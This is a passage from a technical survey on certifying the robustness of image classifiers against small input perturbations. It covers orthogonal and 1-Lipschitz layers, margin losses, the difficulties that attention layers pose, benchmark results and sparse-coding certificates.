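A better bound can only come closer to the encoder's true Lipschitz constant. If that constant is 50, no valid global bound can be below 50. Getting a smaller constant requires changing the encoder.

### Keeping every layer at 1

If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, so is the encoder, and the certified radius is R_F. A linear layer can easily be made 1-Lipschitz by dividing its weight matrix by its spectral norm, but this also shrinks directions that the layer did not stretch. If a layer multiplies one coordinate by 2 and the other by 0.2, dividing by 2 gives factors of 1 and 0.1. After ten such layers, the second coordinate is 10 billion times smaller, so differences along it add almost nothing to the head's margin.

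For this reason, researchers prefer orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. An orthogonal matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix, so all its singular values are 1. Researchers also tend to replace ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with functions that preserve length. A common choice is MaxMin, which sorts pairs of numbers with the larger first. It leaves (3, −1) unchanged, while ReLU turns it into (3, 0).

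An early approach was Parseval regularization, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017. It adds the penalty

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

to the training loss, where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step of the right size on this penalty alone changes each singular value σ to 1.5σ − 0.5σ³. Starting from 0.8, three steps give 0.944, 0.995 and 0.99997.

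In training, though, the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality at every update, and running the correction to completion each time takes too much compute, so the weights end up only approximately orthogonal. If 50 layers each have a spectral norm of 1.01, the product is about 1.64, and a certificate that assumed L = 1 would overstate the radius by 64%. We can make the certificate valid again by measuring the norms after training and dividing the radius by their product.

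### Exactly orthogonal layers

A parameterization avoids the problem by computing W from other numbers, in such a way that W is orthogonal whatever those numbers are. Training adjusts the free numbers, and no penalty is necessary. The Cayley transform is one example. It starts with any square matrix θ and forms A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. The weight matrix is then

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

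The inverse always exists. If (I + A)v were zero for some nonzero v, then v·Av would equal −‖v‖², but v·Av is zero for every skew-symmetric matrix. To check that W is orthogonal, we use Aᵀ = −A to get

WᵀW = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The two middle factors can swap places because both contain only I and A. Each then cancels with the inverse next to it, leaving I.

For example, let θ have 0.5 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere. Then A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. W rotates the plane by about 53 degrees. Replacing 0.5 with another number would change the angle, but the columns would still have length 1.

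Convolutions need an extra step, because an orthogonal filter does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. The Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, preserves lengths and turns a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency. Applying the Cayley transform to each of those matrices makes the convolution orthogonal, but requires transforming the features back and forth in every layer.

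Other layers transform the free parameters differently. AOL (almost-orthogonal layer) only rescales the columns of θ. For each column, it sums the absolute values of that column's dot products with every column, including itself, and divides the column by the square root of the sum. For example, the two-by-two matrix of ones has spectral norm 2. The sum for each column is 4, so AOL halves both columns and the norm becomes 1. If the columns are already perpendicular and of length 1, AOL leaves them unchanged.

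SLL (SDP-based Lipschitz layer) uses AOL's rescaling inside a residual layer, which it designs together with the nonlinear function:

f(x) = x − 2θD⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b),

where D holds the column totals. With one coordinate, θ = 1 and b = 0, this is x − 2·ReLU(x), or −|x|, which is 1-Lipschitz. The usual bound for a residual block would have given 3.

SOC (skew orthogonal convolution) replaces the Cayley transform with the exponential I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, which is also orthogonal when A is skew-symmetric. It works directly on convolutions, computing the terms by applying the convolution repeatedly, but it has to cut the series short. If A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), stopping after A²/2 gives a matrix that stretches every vector by about 12%. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* that SOC layers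 may fail to be 1-Lipschitz for this reason. They also found that LOT, a layer that approximates a matrix square root iteratively, could lose orthogonality during training.

Their own layer, BRO (block reflector orthogonal), needs no series or repeated approximation. It takes a matrix V with fewer columns than rows and computes

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This is a reflection that reverses the part of a vector in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged. If V is the single column (1, 1), W sends (1, 1) to (−1, −1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. The matrix to invert is small, which saves time and memory. A single BRO layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, since rotations by most angles are not reflections, but a deep network can combine many layers.

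The choice of layer made only a small difference to certified accuracy when Lai and colleagues put seven types into the same architecture and trained them on CIFAR-10 with extra generated images. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, certified accuracy ranged from 76.4% for LOT to 78.3% for BRO, with SOC at 78.2% and Cayley at 77.7%.

### Optimizing on orthogonal matrices

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, drop the free parameters and train the orthogonal matrices themselves. An ordinary gradient step would make W slightly non-orthogonal. If G is the gradient, they instead take the skew-symmetric part of WᵀG, which is S = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW), and update

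W ← W · exp(−ηS),

where η is the step size. The exponential is orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so W remains valid.

Computing the exponential exactly would be too slow for a large network, but it is easy to approximate here because each step is small. In the SOC example, stopping the series after A²/2 caused a 12% stretch. If the entries of A are 0.03 instead of 1, the stretch is about one part in ten million. LipNeXt uses more terms for larger steps and the full exponential for the largest. After every pass through the training data, it replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to stop small errors from accumulating.

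LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with wraparound at the edges, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, in four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%.

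This design made it practical to train networks with billions of parameters using fast 16-bit arithmetic. Brau and colleagues caution that the theorems assume exact real numbers, so the low precision makes the certificate depend on the arithmetic of the whole training pipeline.

### Why a 1-Lipschitz network needs a special loss

A Lipschitz constant of 1 limits how fast the margin can shrink, but doesn't make the margin large. A network that gives every class the same score for every input is 1-Lipschitz and certifies nothing. Under the whole-network formula, a margin of 0.01 gives a certified radius of only 0.007. An ordinary network can enlarge its margins by scaling up its weights, but this raises L by the same factor, so the certified radius stays the same. A 1-Lipschitz network can't enlarge its margins this way, so its training loss has to favor larger margins directly.

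The EMMA loss (efficient margin maximization), which Hu and colleagues (2023) introduced with LiResNet and which LipNeXt also uses, works with each rival class separately. For an input whose correct class is y, let f_i be the score of class i and let K_i = L·‖w_y − w_i‖ limit how fast the gap between y and i can change. The current radius against class i is (f_y − f_i)/K_i. If ε is the radius we want to certify, let r_i be the current radius, but not less than 0 or more than ε, and let r_y = 0. The loss is

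−log( exp(f_y) / Σ_i exp(f_i + r_i·K_i) ).

This is the usual cross-entropy loss with r_i·K_i added to the score of each incorrect class. During each update, training treats r_i as a constant.

Suppose the correct class scores 2.0, two rivals score 1.7 and 0.5, every K_i is 1, and ε = 0.5. The first rival's radius is 0.3, which is less than ε, and the handicap raises its score to 2.0, a tie with the correct class. The second rival's radius is 1.5, so the maximum handicap of 0.5 raises its score to 1.0. These handicaps increase the loss from 0.68 to 0.86. Whenever any rival's radius is less than ε, the loss is at least log 2 ≈ 0.69.

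The earlier loss of Tsuzuku and colleagues gives every rival the full handicap even if the network is far from certifying the target. Another earlier loss penalizes only the runner-up class, which is inefficient when there are many classes because pushing one rival away could let another take its place. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Hu and colleagues found that the runner-up changed between successive passes for more than 30% of the training images early in training, compared with about 10% for CIFAR-10.

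The distance between classes limits the certified radii that any loss can achieve. If two images from different classes are a distance d apart, their certified radii cannot add up to more than d, since otherwise the two balls would overlap and points in the overlap would need two different predictions. Lai and colleagues argue more generally that 1-Lipschitz networks have limited capacity and cannot give every training example a large margin. Their logit annealing loss reduces the weight of examples that already have comfortable margins, leaving more capacity for the others. On CIFAR-100, it raised the median certified radius from 0.258 with ordinary cross-entropy to 0.284.

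### The problem with attention

Most of the largest encoders, including DINOv3, are transformers, which are built around attention layers. An attention layer processes a list of vectors called tokens, for example one per image patch. Its output for a token is a linear map applied to a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on the dot products between that token and the others, and the softmax function makes them positive and add up to 1.

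This layer has no global Lipschitz constant. To see why, we can leave out the learned matrices and use two tokens that are single numbers, 0 and s. The first token's dot products with both tokens are 0, so it weights them equally and its output is s/2. If we move the first token from 0 to a tiny δ, its dot product with the second becomes δs, which shifts weight toward the second token. The first token's output changes by about (s²/4 + 1/2)·δ, so the ratio of output change to input change is 1.5 for s = 2, about 100 for s = 20 and about 10,000 for s = 200. Since s can be arbitrarily large, no constant bounds this ratio for every input.

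However, *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that attention does have a Lipschitz constant when its inputs lie in a ball of fixed radius, and *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives local constants for individual attention layers. Pixel values have a limited range, so a transformer can have a finite constant over all possible images, but the bounds we can prove are enormous. Layer normalization helps make these bounds large because it divides each token by the standard deviation of its entries, which magnifies small changes when the entries are nearly equal.

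Newhouse and colleagues tested how keeping the Lipschitz bound small affects accuracy. They trained transformers with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text, after modifying the attention layers and removing layer normalization so that a bound existed. With a bound below 10, accuracy was 21.2%, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary transformer. When they relaxed the limits until accuracy matched, the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. Dividing even a huge R_F by that number gives an input radius that is effectively zero. The network behaved much more mildly than this bound suggests. Its largest internal value on one batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary transformer, but measurements on sample inputs do not prove that the Lipschitz constant is smaller than the bound.

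Changing the attention mechanism can restore a global Lipschitz constant. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens and proves that the layer is then Lipschitz if two of its weight matrices are equal. The bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. Hu and colleagues (2023) tested Lipschitz versions of attention and found none competitive with LiResNet. In *LipShiFT*, Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025) built on a transformer design that replaces attention with shifts and reported the best certified results for transformer-based architectures. But Brau and colleagues know of no transformer that has been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

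*CertViT* (Gupta, 2023) tried to adapt existing transformers by starting from their pretrained weights and alternating between lowering the Lipschitz bound and recovering the original accuracy. Gupta reports better certified accuracy than networks trained with Lipschitz limits from the start, but the robustness results for the pretrained vision transformers come from standard attacks, which cannot prove robustness. The method also changes the encoder's weights, so it can't be used when the encoder must stay as it is. For a standard transformer with fixed weights, there is currently no global Lipschitz bound small enough to give a useful certificate.

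### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

In 2023, LiResNet produced the first certificates of this kind on ImageNet, the standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a certified accuracy of 35.0% at a radius of 36/255. The best results since then come from BRONet, which Lai and colleagues built from BRO layers in 2025, and from LipNeXt in 2026. In the table, "extra images" means the training data included images generated by a diffusion model.

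| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Extra images | ℓ2 radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 36/255 | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 36/255 | 61.6% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
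| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | no | 36/255 | 41.2% | 29.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

A radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, is small. Changing every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by one intensity step moves the image by 0.22, which is outside the ball. At a radius of 108/255, or about 0.42, LipNeXt's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to 55.8%. That is only 1.3 percentage points above BRONet's, although LipNeXt's ordinary accuracy is 5.5 points higher.

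Larger networks reach higher certified accuracy, but the gains are uneven. On ImageNet at radius 1, LipNeXt reaches 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for a 51-million-parameter LiResNet. At radius 36/255, it beats BRONet by only half a percentage point with about 23 times as many parameters, though BRONet also used extra images. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, making LipNeXt four times wider raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, while doubling its depth from 64 to 128 layers made no difference.

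More training data also helps. Hu and colleagues (2026) found that, on CIFAR-10 without extra images, further enlarging LipNeXt improved ordinary accuracy but reduced certified accuracy, so they added generated images to counter the drop. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

The loss in ordinary accuracy is still considerable. A linear head on DINOv3's features classifies 99.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with LipNeXt's 92.7%. Developers also trained the encoder and head of each network in the table together, for one dataset at a time, instead of training separate heads on a reusable encoder.

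### Reusing a 1-Lipschitz encoder

In principle, a developer could train a 1-Lipschitz encoder once, and anyone could then fit a new linear head to its features and use R_F as the certified radius. A support vector machine would be a natural choice of head because it is already trained to maximize distances in feature space.

The closest example is LipSim, a measure of how similar two images look to people. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) first trained a 1-Lipschitz encoder built from SLL layers to imitate DreamSim, an existing similarity measure based on transformers, using ImageNet photographs without labels. They then fine-tuned the encoder on NIGHT, a dataset in which people judged which of two images looked more like a reference image.

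LipSim's certificate applies the pairwise conversion. LipSim scales all feature vectors to length 1 and chooses the candidate image whose features have the larger dot product with those of the reference. The features of the two candidates, φ(x₀) and φ(x₁), therefore act as the weight vectors of a two-class linear head, and the certified radius for changes to the reference image is the margin divided by ‖φ(x₀) − φ(x₁)‖. Each new pair of candidates gives a new head, which requires no training and no new bound on the encoder.

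LipSim agreed with the human judgments 82.9% of the time, and 66.4% of its answers were both correct and certified at a radius of 36/255. At a radius of 108/255, 23.5% were. DreamSim agreed with the human judgments 96.2% of the time, but an attack of size 0.5 reduced that to 46.3%, and one of size 2 reduced it to 0.9%. Another version of LipSim agreed 85.6% of the time without an attack and 72.2% of the time under the attack of size 2.

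These results show that a 1-Lipschitz encoder can learn useful features from a transformer and certify many different linear comparisons. But Ghazanfari and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder for the task on which they certified it, so the results don't show that it can be frozen and reused for new tasks. Ghazanfari and colleagues also used LipSim to find similar images in a collection, but tested its robustness there only with attacks.

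*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* compares several heads, including a linear one and a support vector machine, on encoders trained to have a small Lipschitz constant. But it enforces the constant only at sampled points, so its robustness results are empirical. There is therefore little evidence for the full procedure, in which a developer trains a 1-Lipschitz encoder once, freezes it and certifies new heads on new datasets. The theory covers this procedure completely, but how much certified accuracy the new heads would keep is an open experimental question.

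## How does sparse coding certify without a global Lipschitz constant?

A sparse-coding encoder represents an input as a combination of a few patterns from a fixed collection. We can often prove that most patterns stay unused near a given input, so the encoder only has to be stable on the few that remain. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora, 2020) uses this idea to derive a certificate for a linear classifier on sparse-coding features.

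### The Lasso encoder

The patterns, called atoms, are the columns of a matrix D, the dictionary. There are p atoms, each of length 1 and with as many entries, d, as the input. Given x, the encoder finds the coefficients z that minimize

½‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term measures how far the combination Dz is from x. The second is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, so the encoder uses an atom only if it improves the fit by more than it increases this penalty. Most coefficients end up exactly zero. Statisticians call this problem the Lasso, and its solution is the feature vector φ(x). Sulam and colleagues assume that the solution is unique, which is true under mild conditions.

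For example, with the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and λ = 0.2, the input (1, 0) has features (0.8, 0, 0). The encoder uses only the first atom and shrinks its coefficient from 1 to 0.8 to reduce the penalty.

If two atoms are nearly parallel, a small change in the input can shift a lot of weight from one to the other. If their dot product is 0.98, the coefficients can move about seven times as far as the input. Dictionaries are often overcomplete, with more atoms than the input has coordinates, so some atoms are combinations of others. A global Lipschitz constant has to cover the worst set of atoms the encoder might use for any input.

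The certificate needs only small sets of atoms to behave well. The restricted isometry constant η_s is the smallest number for which

(1 − η_s)‖z‖₂² ≤ ‖Dz‖₂² ≤ (1 + η_s)‖z‖₂²

holds for every z with at most s nonzero entries. If η_s = 0, any s atoms are perpendicular, and D preserves the length of every such z. For the pair with dot product 0.98, η₂ is 0.98.

Computing η_s exactly is generally intractable, because it depends on every set of s atoms, and there are more than 4 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 15 atoms from 120. Two simpler quantities give upper bounds. The mutual coherence μ is the largest absolute dot product between two different atoms. The Babel function B(s) is the largest total that one atom's absolute dot products with s others can reach. To find it, we add up the s largest absolute dot products for each atom and take the largest sum. The three are related by

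η_s ≤ B(s − 1) ≤ (s − 1)·μ.

In the three-atom dictionary, the dot products are 0, 0.6 and 0.8, so μ = 0.8, B(1) = 0.8 and B(2) = 1.4. A Babel value of 1 or more is useless as a bound, because the certificate needs η_s to be below 1.

### The encoder gap

Let r = x − Dφ(x) be the residual, the part of the input that the chosen atoms leave unexplained. Raising an unused atom's coefficient slightly above zero improves the fit at a rate of |D_i·r| and costs λ, so it is worthwhile only if |D_i·r| is greater than λ. For an atom already in use, the gain and the cost must balance exactly, since otherwise changing its coefficient would help. The Lasso's optimality conditions are therefore

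- |D_i·r| = λ for every atom with a nonzero coefficient,
- |D_i·r| ≤ λ for every other atom.

The difference λ − |D_i·r| measures how far atom i is from entering the representation. The encoder gap τ_s(x) is the (s + 1)th smallest of these differences, so at least p − s atoms have a difference of τ_s or more. In the example, the residual is (0.2, 0), its dot products with the atoms are 0.2, 0 and 0.12, and the differences are 0, 0.2 and 0.08, so τ₁ = 0.08 and τ₂ = 0.2.

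Increasing s never shrinks the gap, because it lets us disregard the atoms closest to entering. But it also increases η_s, since more atoms may be in use together. Mehta and Gray introduced the gap in 2013 to study how well sparse coding performs on new data. Sulam and colleagues found positive gaps on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, using learned dictionaries.

### Proving that the features stay close

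The stability lemma says that if τ_s(x) > 2ν, then any input change v of size at most ν moves the features by at most

ν / √(1 − η_s).

The proof starts by showing that the reconstruction Dφ(x) moves no farther than the input. Let α = φ(x) and α′ = φ(x + v), and let c_i and c′_i be the dot products of atom i with the two residuals. By the optimality conditions, c_i·α_i = λ|α_i| and |c_i| ≤ λ, and the same is true of c′ and α′. Therefore

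(c′_i − c_i)(α′_i − α_i) = λ|α′_i| + λ|α_i| − c′_i·α_i − c_i·α′_i ≥ 0.

Let w = D(α′ − α) be the change in the reconstruction. The residual then changes by v − w, and summing the inequality over all atoms gives (v − w)·w ≥ 0. Hence ‖w‖² ≤ v·w ≤ ‖v‖·‖w‖, so ‖w‖ is at most ν. Sulam and colleagues reach the same inequality by rewriting the Lasso as a quadratic program.

Next, consider an atom that is at least τ_s away from entering. Since atoms have length 1, its dot product with the new residual has size at most

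|D_i·r| + |D_i·v| + |D_i·w| ≤ (λ − τ_s) + ν + ν,

which is less than λ when τ_s > 2ν. An atom in use would need exactly λ, so this atom stays out. The same p − s atoms are therefore unused before and after the change, and α′ − α has at most s nonzero entries.

The restricted isometry constant therefore applies and gives (1 − η_s)‖α′ − α‖² ≤ ‖w‖² ≤ ν². Taking square roots completes the proof.

The condition τ_s > 2ν is stricter than necessary. It bounds v and w separately, but the residual changes only by v − w. Since (v − w)·w ≥ 0, expanding ‖(v − w) + w‖² shows that ‖v − w‖ ≤ ‖v‖. The residual therefore changes by at most ν, so τ_s > ν is enough. In the three-atom example, the published condition guarantees that the two inactive atoms stay inactive for input changes below 0.04, and the improved condition raises this to 0.08. The true limit is 0.1, where the atom (0.6, 0.8) becomes active.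 The improved condition is exact for perpendicular atoms.

### The certificate

Let m be the margin at x, and let c_W be the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. Moving the features by ν/√(1 − η_s) reduces the margin by at most c_W times that amount, so the prediction cannot change while ν is below

min{ τ_s/2, m·√(1 − η_s) / c_W }.

This is the local version of the conversion formula. The region has radius τ_s/2, the encoder's Lipschitz constant within it is 1/√(1 − η_s), and m/c_W is a lower bound on R_F. Replacing m/c_W with R_F, which treats each rival class separately, can only increase the certified radius.

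To compute the certificate, we replace η_s with B(s − 1). Suppose the gap is 0.10, the margin is 0.20, the Babel value is 0.36 and c_W is 2. The gap limits the radius to 0.10/2 = 0.05, and the margin limits it to 0.20·√0.64/2 = 0.08, so the certified radius is the smaller of the two, 0.05.

Every value of s gives a valid certificate, so we can try them all and keep the one with the largest radius. Suppose the figures above are for s = 10, and that the gap and the Babel value grow with s as follows.

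| s | Encoder gap | Babel value | Limit from the gap | Limit from the margin | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 15 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The best choice is s = 15, where the two limits are equal. The improved gap condition would double the limits from the gap, making s = 10 the best choice, with a radius of 0.08.

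The Babel values need computing only once per dictionary. For each input, computing the gaps takes one Lasso solution and one dot product per atom. Neither the Babel values nor the gaps depend on the head, so a new head trained on the same dictionary requires only new margins and a new c_W.

The certificate applies to the exact Lasso solution, because the optimality conditions define the gap. An iterative solver that stops early may return slightly different features. Sulam and colleagues used 25 iterations of a fast solver during training. At deployment, they used the solver only to find which atoms are active, then calculated the coefficients exactly from a formula.

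### Tests on synthetic data and handwritten digits

Sulam and colleagues designed their synthetic test to satisfy the theory's assumptions. They used a dictionary of 120 atoms in 100 dimensions with a coherence of 0.054, close to the minimum of about 0.041 for a dictionary of that size. They combined randomly chosen atoms into signals, scaled each signal to length 1, labeled it with a random linear classifier on its features, and discarded signals with margins below 0.05. The classifier was therefore 100% accurate before any attack.

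They then attacked it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the classifier's error while staying inside the ball. No label changed at perturbation sizes up to the smallest certified radius in the dataset, as the theorem requires. Accuracy fell only at noticeably larger perturbations, so the certificate was somewhat loose.

In a second synthetic dataset, no linear head could separate the classes perfectly. Some points lay almost on the boundary, so the smallest certified radius was useless. Sulam and colleagues instead chose a margin that 75% of the validation examples reached with the correct label, and certified at least 75% accuracy up to the corresponding radius.

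For real data they used MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. They trained a dictionary of 256 atoms together with the head, adding a penalty that pushed the atoms toward being perpendicular. On 200 test images, certified accuracy was comparable to that of randomized smoothing, which certifies by averaging predictions over random noise. With only 200 images, a method that certifies 80% of them has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

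Smoothing also replaced the original classifier with a noisy version, and each noise level needed a different one. Its guarantee had a 0.01% chance of error at each input. The sparse-coding certificate held with certainty for the original classifier and took far less computation, but it requires a Lasso encoder, while smoothing works with any classifier.

The gap may not have been necessary to certify the MNIST encoder. The images have 784 pixels, so 256 atoms can be linearly independent, and the training penalty favors this. If they are, the smallest singular value σ of D is positive. The reconstruction moves no farther than the input, so the features move at most 1/σ times as far as the input, and 1/σ is a global Lipschitz constant. The head's R_F multiplied by σ is then a certified radius, whatever the gap. This argument fails for an overcomplete dictionary, like the one in the synthetic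 tests, because some nonzero combinations of its atoms sum to zero. The gap is then necessary.

### The ceiling on the radius

The quantity λ − |D_i·r| is at most λ, so the published certificate is at most λ/2, however large the margin is. The two MNIST models used λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.3, so their certified radii could not exceed 0.10 and 0.15. The improved gap condition would double these limits.

A larger λ raises the ceiling but removes information from the features. Suppose the atoms are perpendicular and an input's dot products with three of them are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. The encoder subtracts λ from each and replaces negative results with zero.

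| λ | Features | τ₂ | Ceiling λ/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3, 0.05, 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

The larger λ doubles the gap, but it removes the second atom from the features, along with any class differences that depended on it. In the MNIST test, the model with λ = 0.3 certified larger radii than the one with λ = 0.2 but was less accurate. The theory assumes inputs of length at most 1. With λ = 1, every such input has all-zero features, so the classifier gives the same answer for all of them.

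### What the generalization bound adds

A certificate applies to one input at a time and doesn't tell us how often new inputs will be robust. Sulam and colleagues address this with a separate theorem about the robust loss, which is the largest loss that a perturbation of size ν can cause. If every training example has an encoder gap above 2ν and there are enough examples, then with high probability the average robust loss on the training set is close to the expected robust loss on new data. The difference is roughly

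√((d + 1)p / m),

where m is now the number of training examples, the loss lies between 0 and 1, and the formula omits logarithmic factors and smaller terms. The perturbation size affects only a term that shrinks like 1/m, so the extra cost of robustness is mild when there is plenty of data.

The theorem shows how the dictionary's size and the gap affect learning, but the bound is too loose for the MNIST experiment. With d = 784, p = 256 and all 60,000 training images, the expression is about 1.8, while two values of a loss between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. The certificates for individual inputs don't depend on this bound.

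### Certificates that assume how the data arose

The 2020 certificate builds on an earlier analysis that needed much stronger assumptions. In *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures*, Romano, Aberdam and colleagues (2018) assumed that every clean input is exactly DΓ, where D is a known dictionary and Γ is a code with at most k nonzero entries. This kind of assumption about how the data arose is called a generative model. Their encoder looks for the sparsest code that reproduces the perturbed input to within the perturbation size ε.

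The true code and the encoder's answer both reproduce the perturbed input to within ε, so their reconstructions differ by at most 2ε. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, so near-isometry limits it to 2ε/√(1 − η₂ₖ). For two classes, with w the difference between their weight vectors, the prediction cannot change if

ε < m* · √(1 − η₂ₖ) / (2‖w‖),

where m* is the smallest margin over all the data. (Their version counts nonzero entries within each neighborhood of the signal, which suits convolutional dictionaries.) No gap appears, because the generative model already guarantees that a sparse code exists. But a user can't check that a photograph is exactly a combination of a few known atoms. Romano and colleagues also tested their approach on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and acknowledged that their assumptions do not hold there, so those results only measure resistance to an attack.

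Sulam and colleagues replaced the generative model with a positive encoder gap, which anyone can measure at a given input. They argue that this assumption is weaker because signals made from a few atoms plus a little noise already have a positive gap. For k atoms, noise of size ν and λ = 4ν, their appendix gives a gap of at least (4 − 7.5μ)ν. The derivation omits a factor of k and the noise's direct effect on the residual. With both included, the bound is (3 − 7.5kμ)ν. Under their limit on k, this is still positive if the coherence μ is below 0.2, so their conclusion holds for such dictionaries, but with a much smaller guaranteed gap.

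Romano and colleagues also analyzed multilayer sparse coding, in which each layer encodes the previous layer's output. Papyan, Romano and Elad had shown in 2017 that an ordinary convolutional network can be seen as a crude version of this, with each layer estimating its code by a single multiplication and a ReLU. Solving a Lasso at every layer gives better guarantees, but the error bound still grows by a factor of 7.5·√k per layer, where k is the number of nonzero entries in a patch of that layer's code. With four nonzero entries per patch, the factor is 15, so after three layers the bound is 3,375 times the original perturbation.

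*Structural Extensions of Basis Pursuit* (Szeghy, Aslan and colleagues, 2022) addresses this accumulation by treating all the layers as one large sparse-coding problem. Its theorem also covers encoders that switch whole groups of atoms on or off together. If the code uses few enough groups and λ is large enough for the perturbation, the encoder activates no atoms outside the groups in the true code, and each coefficient stays close to its true value. For the ordinary Lasso, the theorem lowers the limit on each coefficient's error from 7.5 to 6 times the perturbation size.

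This version still assumes that the clean input is exactly DΓ. Szeghy and colleagues say the theory does not cover their experiments on synthetic data and MNIST. They trained ordinary networks to estimate the strength of each group quickly, without solving the sparse-coding problem. These networks resisted attacks fairly well, but the attacks were designed against the slower encoder and then transferred, which is an easier test than a direct attack.

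### From sparse codes to ReLU networks

Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, extended the argument to ordinary ReLU networks, where a unit that outputs zero corresponds to an unused atom. If unit i has weights w_i and bias b_i, and w_i·t + b_i < 0 at input t, the unit stays off until t has moved by at least |w_i·t + b_i| / ‖w_i‖. Within that distance we can delete the unit, and the remaining weight matrix may have a much smaller spectral norm than the full one.

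For example, suppose a layer has two units, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 4) and constants 0 and −2. At the input (1, 0), the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. The full matrix has spectral norm 4, so if R_F = 0.4, the global certificate gives a radius of 0.4/4 = 0.1. The second unit stays off for any input change smaller than 2/4 = 0.5, and the matrix without that unit has norm 1. The certified radius is then min{0.5, 0.4} = 0.4.

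With several layers, we divide the allowed movement at each layer by the product of the reduced norms before it. We can choose how many inactive units to rely on, just as we choose s for a sparse code. Relying on fewer leaves larger matrices but allows a larger region, because we can leave out a unit that is about to switch on and would otherwise shrink the region to almost nothing. Muthukumar and Sulam test one candidate radius at a time, because trying every combination of choices across layers would take too long. For each candidate, they keep as many units off as that radius allows and check whether the margin is large enough. They prove that this finds the best choice for each candidate in a ReLU network, and a binary search then finds the largest radius that passes.

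Their general theorem includes the sparse-coding certificate as a special case, but it divides the margin by twice the spectral norm of the head's weight matrix instead of by c_W. This makes the limit set by the margin smaller by a factor of at least √2. Pairwise division would avoid this loss.

They tested networks with two hidden layers of 500 units on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The comparison methods, FastLip and RecurJac, bound the network's derivatives throughout a region around the input. On normally trained networks, RecurJac certified the most, and the new method did about as well as FastLip. On networks trained with a penalty that pushed the weight vectors toward perpendicular, the new method was the best on MNIST and among the best on SVHN. It was also much faster. Its local constants were typically two to three times smaller than the global ones, which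 helps but is far from enough to make the bounds useful on large ordinary networks.

### Why the method has stayed with small models

The largest certified results in this line of work are on MNIST and SVHN. One obstacle to going further is that images suit convolutional dictionaries, which repeat the same filter at every position, and neighboring copies overlap. For instance, a filter with three equal entries has a dot product of 2/3 with its copy shifted by one pixel. Each copy has a neighbor on both sides, so B(2) is at least 4/3, and the computable certificate fails once s reaches 3. Sulam and colleagues acknowledge that the coherence conditions may be too restrictive for these dictionaries, and suggest measuring the gap and sparsity within each neighborhood of the image instead.

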